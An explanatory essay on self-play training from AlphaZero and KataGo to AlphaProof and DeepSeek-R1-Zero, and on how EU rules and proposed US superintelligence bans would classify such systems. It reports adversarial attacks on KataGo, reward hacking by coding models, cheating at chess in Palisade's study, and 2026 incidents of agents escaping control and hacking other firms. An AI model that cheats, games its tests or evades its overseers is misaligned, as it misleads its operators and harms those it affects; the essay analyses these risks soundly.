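Even a program that far surpasses humans in an exact simulator can have a serious weakness. KataGo is a free Go program that learns by AlphaZero-style self-play, and professionals have used it for training since 2019. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to beat it. The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

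The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo evaluates such rings very inaccurately. At 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, it lost 97% of its games to the attacker. It still lost 82% with a million simulations per move and 72% with ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

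The attacking program loses to amateurs and wins only by exploiting a particular flaw in its opponent. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. People have since used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developers then added positions with such rings to its training. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other,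 the researchers trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network.

| Defence | Simulations per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of the same training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More of the same training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
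| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks require more resources, and they worked well against attackers that had stopped learning. None of them stopped a new attacker, even though most new attacks were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

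Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Programs for games with hidden information learn to be unpredictable, which could make them harder to exploit, but there is some evidence against this. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play programs for small poker games did badly when an adversary took away selected actions at important moments. In the family of games it tested most closely, the adversary's advantage over random removal rose from 2.2-fold in the smallest game to 4.8-fold in the largest. An enemy in war can also remove options, for example by jamming a radio or destroying a bridge.

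The KataGo results also weaken the evidence from matches against humans. Niemeijer had 20 games over three weeks to find a flaw in Ataraxos, and the pilot had five dogfights against Heron's program. Professionals studied KataGo for years without finding the ring attack, which was then discovered by a program trained to find such flaws. A 5–0 result is therefore very weak evidence of how a weapon would perform against an enemy with time and computers to look for its weaknesses.

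In Go, such a flaw loses someone a game, but if a fleet of drones all ran the same network, an enemy who found the flaw could use it against every drone until the owner retrained the software. The attackers on KataGo could run its network as often as they liked, and an enemy normally couldn't do that with a secret weapon. But an enemy might recover the network from a crashed or captured drone, and may not even need it, since the researcher who beat the KataGo bot by hand had no access to that bot's network.

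Will Roper, who was in charge of Air Force technology at the time of the U-2 test, said that AI was still too easy to trick for fully autonomous aircraft and that human pilots provided extra assurance. How much assurance they provide depends on whether they can tell that something is wrong. In its games against the attacker, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the last move, so a supervisor who relied on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

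## Self-play training beyond games

The US Air Force used a training method developed for games, rather than a chess engine itself, to run a U-2's radar. Researchers have applied related methods to mathematics, computer code and the training of chatbots. Anyone assessing how dangerous AlphaZero is must therefore decide whether to judge it as a finished program or as a step towards more general systems.

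### The program and the learning algorithm

People use the name AlphaZero both for a learning algorithm, which mastered three games, and for a network trained with it, which plays one game. Playing more games won't change a trained network, but anyone can run the algorithm again on a new problem.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes this distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, partly in reply to a reader who thought that narrow AI would never lead to superintelligence. As an example of a truly narrow algorithm, he invents a formula for parole decisions:

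c² + 2a + 99,999b

Here c is the seriousness of the crime from 1 to 10, a is the offender's age, and b records whether the offender is black. The formula is grossly racist, but it can't even take a chess position as input. Alexander says AlphaZero's learning algorithm can learn any board game but couldn't learn to invent rockets, because it can't play rocket design against itself and see which side won. He concludes that the algorithm is neither infinitely narrow nor infinitely general. "Any board game" is a slight exaggeration, since the original algorithm doesn't suit games with hidden pieces, such as Stratego.

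Alexander expected learning algorithms to become more general, moving from board games to video games, then skills such as writing, and eventually whole careers. Much of this has happened, but not quite by that route. Chatbots learned to write by predicting text, and developers added reinforcement learning later. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told the video journalist Cleo Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, that his team had thought language might need up to three more breakthroughs. Transformers with some reinforcement learning were enough. AlphaZero is therefore one ancestor of today's general systems, but probably not the most important one.

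### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which the Air Force later adapted for the U-2. In place of a game's exact rules, its search uses a learned model with three parts:

s₀ = h(o)

(r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k−1}, a_k)

(p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)

The function h turns an observation, such as a video game screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. For each action the search considers, g predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. From that state, f predicts move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position.

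MuZero's training compares its model's predictions with the moves the search chose, the rewards the program received and the game's outcome. The model isn't trained to reproduce the screen, so in a racing game it can leave out the scenery and track the other cars. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

MuZero doesn't need to be given the rules, so the method can be used on many more problems. But it still had to train by playing the real game. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. A computer can easily run that much play, but this amount of practice is impossible for most tasks that involve people.

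### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

Researchers can also use the method outside games by describing a problem as a game. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) did this for matrix multiplication in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two 2×2 grids takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his technique twice multiplies two 4×4 grids with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

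AlphaTensor plays a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the calculation still to be done. Each move subtracts a simple array that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. AlphaTensor loses a point for each move, so the calculation with the fewest multiplications gets the best score. It reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers to 47, but only in an arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

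*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which plays a similar game with computer code. Each move adds one processor instruction, and the score depends on whether the program sorts numbers correctly and how fast it runs. AlphaDev found a program for sorting three numbers that uses 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. Its routines went into a standard library for the programming language C++.

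Neither program's output could hurt anyone, but they may still affect more dangerous systems, because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications. Hassabis told Abram that a 5% speed-up would be a huge saving when companies spend tens of billions of dollars on training, and that such discoveries feed back into AI itself. If multiplication accounted for all of a $10 billion training budget, the saving would be almost $500 million. AlphaTensor's 47-step method doesn't provide this saving, since neural networks use ordinary arithmetic. Even a saving of that size would matter much less to AI progress than better chips do.

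### AlphaProof

AlphaProof uses a language model and AlphaZero's kind of training to prove mathematical theorems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* how they turned proof into something like a game. They used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

When theorem proving is treated as a game, the position is a list of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command in Lean that changes this list, for example by splitting the goal "P and Q" into the separate goals P and Q. The program wins when no goals remain and Lean accepts the complete proof, so, as in chess, no human has to judge the result.

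AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, or proof step, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits into parts, only the part that takes the most steps counts. Suppose a problem can be split into parts that need 2 and 9 steps, or into parts that need 6 each. The uneven split takes fewer steps in total, 11 against 12, but it scores −9 and the even split scores −6. AlphaProof therefore learns to divide hard problems into parts of similar difficulty.

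A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain in the proof, and a tree search tries the tactics out. AlphaZero's network started from random parameters, but this one was first trained to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written.

The next difficulty was finding enough practice problems. Every game of chess begins from the same position, but learning mathematics requires many different problems, and people had translated very few into Lean. The researchers used a version of Google's Gemini model to turn about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations changed the meaning, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days,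 equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for 20 days.

For the hardest problems AlphaProof trains again. It generates easier, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem and practises on those before returning to the original. The researchers tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, and the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates:

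| Computing per problem | IMO problems solved (without geometry) | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Human contestants had nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof took two to three days for each one it solved. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer, Gemini proposed candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

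According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by combining Monte Carlo tree search with ordinary written reasoning. Two other systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Aristotle and one of those two have also written out solutions in Lean to open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

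AlphaProof is hard to place on a scale from narrow to general. It can only produce Lean proofs, but those can be about anything someone can state precisely, including software. A proof that a program never reveals a password makes the program safer, while a disproof would describe a case in which the program does reveal it, which would be useful to a thief. AlphaProof's results are in competition mathematics, not hacking, and someone would first have to describe the software in Lean. Still, a chess engine's output could never help a thief in this way, however well the engine played.

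### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reasoning models also learn from tasks that a program can check. Developers often show a pretrained model examples of good reasoning first. The January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this step and went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning.

The model wrote out its working and a final answer to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. Training rewarded correct answers and use of the required format for the working and the answer. It did not score the content of the working, so the model could find its own way of reasoning.

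For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts. The training procedure compares the reward r_i of each attempt with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Training favours attempts with a high A_i, and dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. If the format reward is left out, a correct attempt has an A_i of about +1.3 when three of eight attempts are correct, and about +2.6 when it is the only correct one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

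AlphaZero rarely has trouble finding practice at the right level, because its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is. A language model needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and people usually supply them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), however, one model both sets and solves programming problems. It gets no reward for setting a problem that is trivial or impossible.

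The training raised the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's reasoning became much longer, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. The reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, so for DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for the public, the company added readable examples and training on human preferences.

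| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | Text prediction and human proofs | Text prediction |
| Practice | Games against itself | Problems translated into Lean | Problems with known answers or tests |
| What decides success | The rules of the game | Lean | A program that checks the answer |
| Opponent | A copy of itself | None | None |
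| Tree search | Yes | Yes | No |

DeepSeek tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but couldn't get it to keep improving the model. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess game, and it was hard to train a network to judge a half-finished answer. Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learns from its own scored attempts, but that idea is older than AlphaZero, so the similarity doesn't prove that R1-Zero's method came from AlphaZero.

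This kind of training also carries a risk that is not apparent in chess. A program learns whatever earns the reward, and in chess it can earn the reward for checkmate only by actually checkmating its opponent. A coding model, however, can pass its tests by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to score R1-Zero's reasoning because a model can learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

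In Palisade's chess study, the two models that cheated without prompting had both learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The two that cheated only after prompting were not reasoning models. Four models are too few to show that the training caused this difference, and the reasoning models may have been better at finding a way to cheat. But the pattern is what one would expect if rewarding a model for results teaches it to look for shortcuts.

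### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, wants to take learning from experience much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that language models have already used up much of the best human writing, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries people haven't made. AlphaZero went beyond human knowledge by learning from its own games, but only in a simulated world with a clear score.

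Silver and Sutton expect future agents to have a chatbot's breadth and learn as AlphaZero did. Such an agent would act in the real world for months or years instead of answering one question at a time. Its rewards would come from measurements, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a rater's opinion of whether its advice sounds good. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as an early example because it generated far more proofs than people had written for it.

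The argument that self-play can take programs beyond human performance is convincing, since AlphaZero plainly got there, but the argument is weaker on replacing human data. AlphaProof and R1-Zero both began by learning to predict enormous amounts of human text, and nobody has shown that a program could acquire a chatbot's breadth without such text.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that an agent that pursues a goal for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and that one that reasons in its own way may be harder to understand. But they expect such an agent to notice when people are unhappy with it and adapt, and they want users' feedback to adjust its rewards. They also point out that real-world experience, such as running a drug trial, takes time, which would slow progress.

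Measured rewards could encourage the wrong behavior even in everyday uses. A health assistant rewarded whenever its user's resting heart rate falls might favor beta blockers, a type of heart medicine, over exercise because the pills work faster. Feedback would correct this only if the user noticed in time and knew what was wrong. Slow feedback also wouldn't limit training in hacking, where feedback is almost immediate.

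Silver left DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that investors valued it at $5 billion in April 2026, when it raised $1.1 billion in the largest first funding round in European history. Three of its new co-founders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners".

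*AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had no product as of June. Its valuation therefore reflects investors' hopes and is poor evidence that the method will work. Other researchers also see more than one way forward. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from DeepMind, lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

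### Hassabis on chess and AI going rogue

In the interview with Abram, about ten years after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Hassabis recalled watching AlphaZero learn chess in a day. It played randomly in the morning, and at lunchtime Hassabis, a strong player, could still just about compete with it. By teatime it was better than every grandmaster, and by dinner better than the world champion.

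Later in the conversation he named two big worries about AI. One was that individuals or states would use beneficial technology for harm. The other was AI "going rogue", which he expected to become a concern within two to four years as agents carried out whole tasks by themselves. Developers would have to specify goals clearly and make sure agents couldn't get around their restrictions, which he called an incredibly hard technical problem.

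ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presented the chess story and the warning together in a 15-minute video, but Hassabis's warning concerned agents, not chess programs. He said it did not apply to the systems of the day. He also told Abram that models like Gemini need AlphaZero's ability to search and plan, and that nobody had fully worked out how to add it. He didn't connect this with the warning, although a general model that plans as well as AlphaZero would presumably be harder to keep within its restrictions.

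By October 2026 Hassabis sounded more urgent. Discussing that year's hacking incidents at a summit in Dublin, he said current systems weren't yet powerful enough to do major damage, but bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security didn't catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026).

He told Abram that he would have liked researchers to spend an extra decade or two building general AI carefully in the laboratory, while the public benefited from narrow programs such as AlphaFold, which use the same general algorithms for one purpose. This would have delayed the risks that come with chatbots. Narrow programs in dangerous fields would still have posed risks, however, and the general algorithms would still have existed for others to use.

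### Whether an engine answers for its successors

AlphaZero's harmlessness as a chess player is little evidence that its training method is safe for other uses. The rules of chess ensured that each training game was scored correctly, and they limited the output to chess moves, which have little effect outside the game. Neither protection applies when someone uses similar training on code or on a person's health.

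It would be unfair to count the dangers of later systems against AlphaZero. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already learning from games against itself in the 1950s, and a backgammon program called TD-Gammon reached nearly world-class strength this way in the early 1990s. If AlphaZero is to blame for reasoning models, then so are these programs, and so is the machine translation research that produced the transformer, which chatbots depend on far more. By this standard hardly any basic research in computing would be acceptable, and AlphaZero would also deserve credit for every useful proof and faster program that followed.

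The defence works better for some people than for others. DeepMind set out to build general AI and used games as a testing ground, so it had good reason to expect the method to spread, and it was reasonable to ask what publishing it would lead to. That question doesn't apply to a volunteer who makes Stockfish slightly better at endgames. If every chess engine disappeared, the companies that train reasoning models would still have the published method and would lose almost nothing.

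## Where laws and proposed bans draw the line

Lawmakers who want to regulate chatbots but leave chess programs alone need a legal test that separates the two. The European Union has applied one since August 2025. In the United States, a bill introduced in September 2026 would ban some AI systems, partly because of how many things they can do.

### EU rules based on use

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

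A few uses, such as social scoring, are illegal. "High-risk" uses, such as hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits, are legal but come with strict duties, including human oversight and record-keeping. Companies that offer chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Most other systems count as minimal risk and face no new duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives AI-enabled video games and spam filters as examples, and a chess engine clearly belongs with the video games.

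These rules take account of a system's stakes, which can't be judged from how narrow it is. The Dutch model that scored childcare benefit applications would be high-risk today. So would most programs that calculate drug doses, because they are medical devices, even if they were as narrow as a chess engine. But the Act probably wouldn't cover Robodebt, since it excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. The Act also exempts purely military AI, so it wouldn't apply to a European version of the program that ran a U-2's radar.

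In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties. The duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and in August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments left the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged.

### EU rules for general-purpose models

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototypes before putting them on the market.

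The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a test that developers can apply more easily. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

Training compute, the total number of operations, reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from. A common approximation for language models is

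C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission included language in the test because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. This matters for game engines, as AlphaZero's training shows. Five thousand chips generated its chess games for nine hours, and each could perform at most 92 trillion simple operations a second. That gives an upper limit of

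5,000 × 32,400 s × 92 × 10¹² ≈ 1.5 × 10²²

operations, well below the threshold. But the Go version trained for 13 days, which puts its upper limit at about 5 × 10²³. A test based only on compute might therefore have counted AlphaZero as general-purpose in Go but not in chess.

Game-playing models are among the Guidelines' own examples, which all assume 10²⁴ operations in this table:

| Model trained for | Does it meet the test? | Is it general-purpose? |
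|---|---|---|
| Predicting a broad range of internet text | Yes | Probably |
| Chess or video games | No, if it can't generate text, speech, or images or video from text | No, if it can do only that |
| Weather or physical systems | No, on the same condition | No, if it can do only that |
| Transcribing speech | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
| Sharpening images | Yes | No, if it can do only that |
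| Music from lyrics and other text | Yes | No, if it can do only that |

A chess engine is excluded because it doesn't produce language and because it has only one use. The speech program writes text and exceeds the numerical threshold, but it still doesn't count because it is too narrow. Conversely, a model that fails the numerical test can still count if it is unusually general. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, compares the test to a rebuttable presumption, which holds unless someone shows otherwise.

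The examples aren't fully consistent. A program that sharpens images doesn't create them from text, so on a strict reading it should fail the test. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) criticises the classification as vague, though probably on purpose, and warns that companies still have to assess their models closely. The Guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

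Companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must document how they built it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company must then also test the model for serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can contest this classification, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

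The Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The rules affect many companies. When the Guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

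### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, cites incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also accuses OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of doing nothing meaningful to honour their promises to stop development if their models outgrew their safeguards.

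*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A chess engine is superhuman in only one domain, so it falls outside this definition. But because the definition says "domains or tasks", it would cover a program that beat every human at hundreds of board games, even though all those games belong to one domain. The summary also doesn't specify which humans it means. If it means average adults, today's best chatbots could already qualify, because they match an average adult on a very wide range of written tasks.

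The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, S. 5493, is narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This wording excludes the board-game program, because hundreds of board games do not make up most tasks. It also makes the case that current chatbots are superintelligent harder to argue. A separate definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however narrow the system is.

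The bill would also pause work on a broader category, advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained using 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems.

The other part bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Two others are the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

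Critics focus on this list. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that a system with just one of the listed characteristics would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. In their September press release, Sanders and Casar said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, their bill would ban models that companies already sell.

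The criticism is persuasive because the bill covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research as well as those that "automate" it. A press release doesn't settle what a law means, and courts might read "automate" as requiring that AI do the whole job, but that reading wouldn't exempt systems that greatly accelerate research. Some evidence suggests that this acceleration has begun. According to Reason, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. It wouldn't pause chess engines or most other small programs, but the objection is about leading chatbots.

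If the sponsors want to stop exactly these models, their position is coherent, but the bill is much broader than its title suggests. Intentional or reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. A developer may not know whether a model can deceive people until someone has trained and tested it, and by then the developer may have broken the law.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies endorsed the bill, but gives it little chance of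 passing a Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill hasn't become law. In an interview released in November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that would deal only with AI that builds better AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligence.

### Aguirre's caps and the superintelligence statement

Anthony Aguirre proposed a different ban in 2025. He wants governments to cap the compute used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations and the speed at which it runs at 10²⁰ operations per second. Few companies make the specialised chips such models need, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain.

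Below the caps, Aguirre would regulate systems by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. Developers of systems that rank high in all three would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they hadn't been careless. Developers of more limited systems would be protected from this liability, which would give companies a reason to build them. A chess engine strong in only one of the three properties would therefore face few rules, but one trained with 10²⁸ operations would be illegal because the cap applies regardless of what a model does.

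In October 2025 Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it. According to the wording in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the ban should last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it.

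The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No chess engine could come close to meeting this standard. It is much higher than the one in Sanders and Casar's summary, which an AI could meet by matching people on a broad range of tasks. A law would also have to specify how to recognise such a system before someone builds it. The statement could leave this out because it was an appeal to governments and had no penalties.

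### Five systems under the same tests

The EU rules and the American proposals give different results for the same systems. Consider five, with rough or invented figures for training compute:

- A chess engine like AlphaZero, with 10²² operations.
- A very costly game engine, with 2 × 10²⁵. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent, training would cost about $28 million.
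- A biological design model that learned from genetic sequences, with 10²⁴.
- A theorem prover like AlphaProof, with 7 × 10²³. That is what 80,000 chip-days come to at 10¹⁴ operations a second.
- A public chatbot with tools, with 10²⁶.

| Test | Chess engine | Costly game engine | Biological design model | Theorem prover | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk use | No | No | Usually not | No | Depends on the use |
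| EU general-purpose model | No | No | Uncertain | Probably not | Yes |
| EU systemic risk | No | No | Only if general-purpose | Probably not | Presumed |
| Sanders–Casar pause | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar permanent ban | No | No | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly |
| Aguirre's training cap | No | No | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence statement | No | No | No | No | Not yet |

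The EU's rules and the proposed American pause could treat a game engine trained above the 10²⁵ threshold differently. The EU applies the threshold only to general-purpose models, so the engine is exempt. If the American bill follows its summary, its definition won't mention what a system can do, so the pause would apply to the engine even though stopping a company from training a better chess program would make nobody safer.

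The biological design model is the hardest to classify. It doesn't produce language, so it fails the Commission's numerical test. But the Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data through self-supervision, should count as general. In self-supervision, the right answers come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict the next word. A large model that learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence fits this description well. It may also perform many distinct tasks within biology, which is why Bengio and colleagues class such models as general-purpose. The Act doesn't specify whether tasks within a single field are distinct enough for a model to count as general.

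If the biological model doesn't count as general-purpose, its developer avoids the duties on systemic risk, because the Act treats such risk as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The developer of a leading chatbot has to assess whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer of a program that designs viral genomes might not have to, even though such a program could help an expert more. If scientists develop and use the program only for research, the Act exempts it anyway.

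The American bill comes closer to basing its ban on danger. A model that could help design biological weapons would have a banned characteristic even if it were extremely narrow, and MegaSyn might qualify too. But a tool for designing vaccines may need some of the same abilities, so the bill, read strictly, could ban some of the programs most likely to produce the medical breakthroughs Casar hopes for from AI.

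The theorem prover writes its proofs as Lean code, which the Commission counts as text, so a prover with 7 × 10²³ operations meets both parts of the numerical test. It would probably still be exempt because it can only write proofs, just as the speech program can only transcribe. However, its proofs can also be about software, so someone could argue that its tasks are more varied than that. Under the American bill, the prover would have a banned characteristic only if it helped substantially with hacking or AI research.

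The chatbot is the only one of the five that clearly counts as general-purpose under EU law. If a company uses it to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules will also apply to that use. Under Aguirre's scheme, how the chatbot is regulated depends on how independently it acts, so giving it more tools could expose its developer to strict liability.

### Breadth, use, compute and measured capability

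Regulating by use makes the most sense when a program has one known purpose. Officials who deploy a benefits model know that it will affect people's incomes, and the law can require them to check its decisions. Regulating by use also exempts Stockfish without requiring anyone to decide how general it is. But lawmakers have to think of each dangerous use in advance, and criminals won't register what they use a program for. A chatbot's developer also can't know whether a user will next ask for a recipe or a phishing email.

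That last problem is the best reason to regulate models by how many things they can do. A company that makes a model with thousands of uses knows more about it than the businesses that build on it, so it's reasonable to make the company test and document it. Narrowness is a much weaker reason to exempt a program. The weather model in the Commission's example is harmless because of its subject, and a similarly specialised model trained on viruses could be dangerous.

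Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But the European Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. MegaSyn ran on a 2015 Mac, which at a trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10²³ operations. Better methods also make any fixed threshold less useful. The Stratego program Ataraxos is much stronger than DeepNash but was far cheaper to train, so a compute threshold between the two would have applied only to the weaker program.

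Compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. Even for that purpose, it works mainly for large language models, whose abilities have tended to grow with training. Regulators can't use it to find a small biology program with a dangerous specialty.

Measured capability is the most direct criterion because it shows whether a system can do something dangerous. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate would create a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for regulating advanced AI. Such tests could hold a virus-design program and a chatbot to the same standard, which a chess engine would easily meet.

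But a test is useful only to the extent that it predicts real harm. OpenAI's o3 outperformed most experts on virology questions, while chatbots made little difference to how many novices could complete the core laboratory tasks. Lawmakers who relied on the first result would have overestimated the danger to the public from novices. A test can also miss an ability that appears only when a user adds tools or asks in an unusual way, so a good result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

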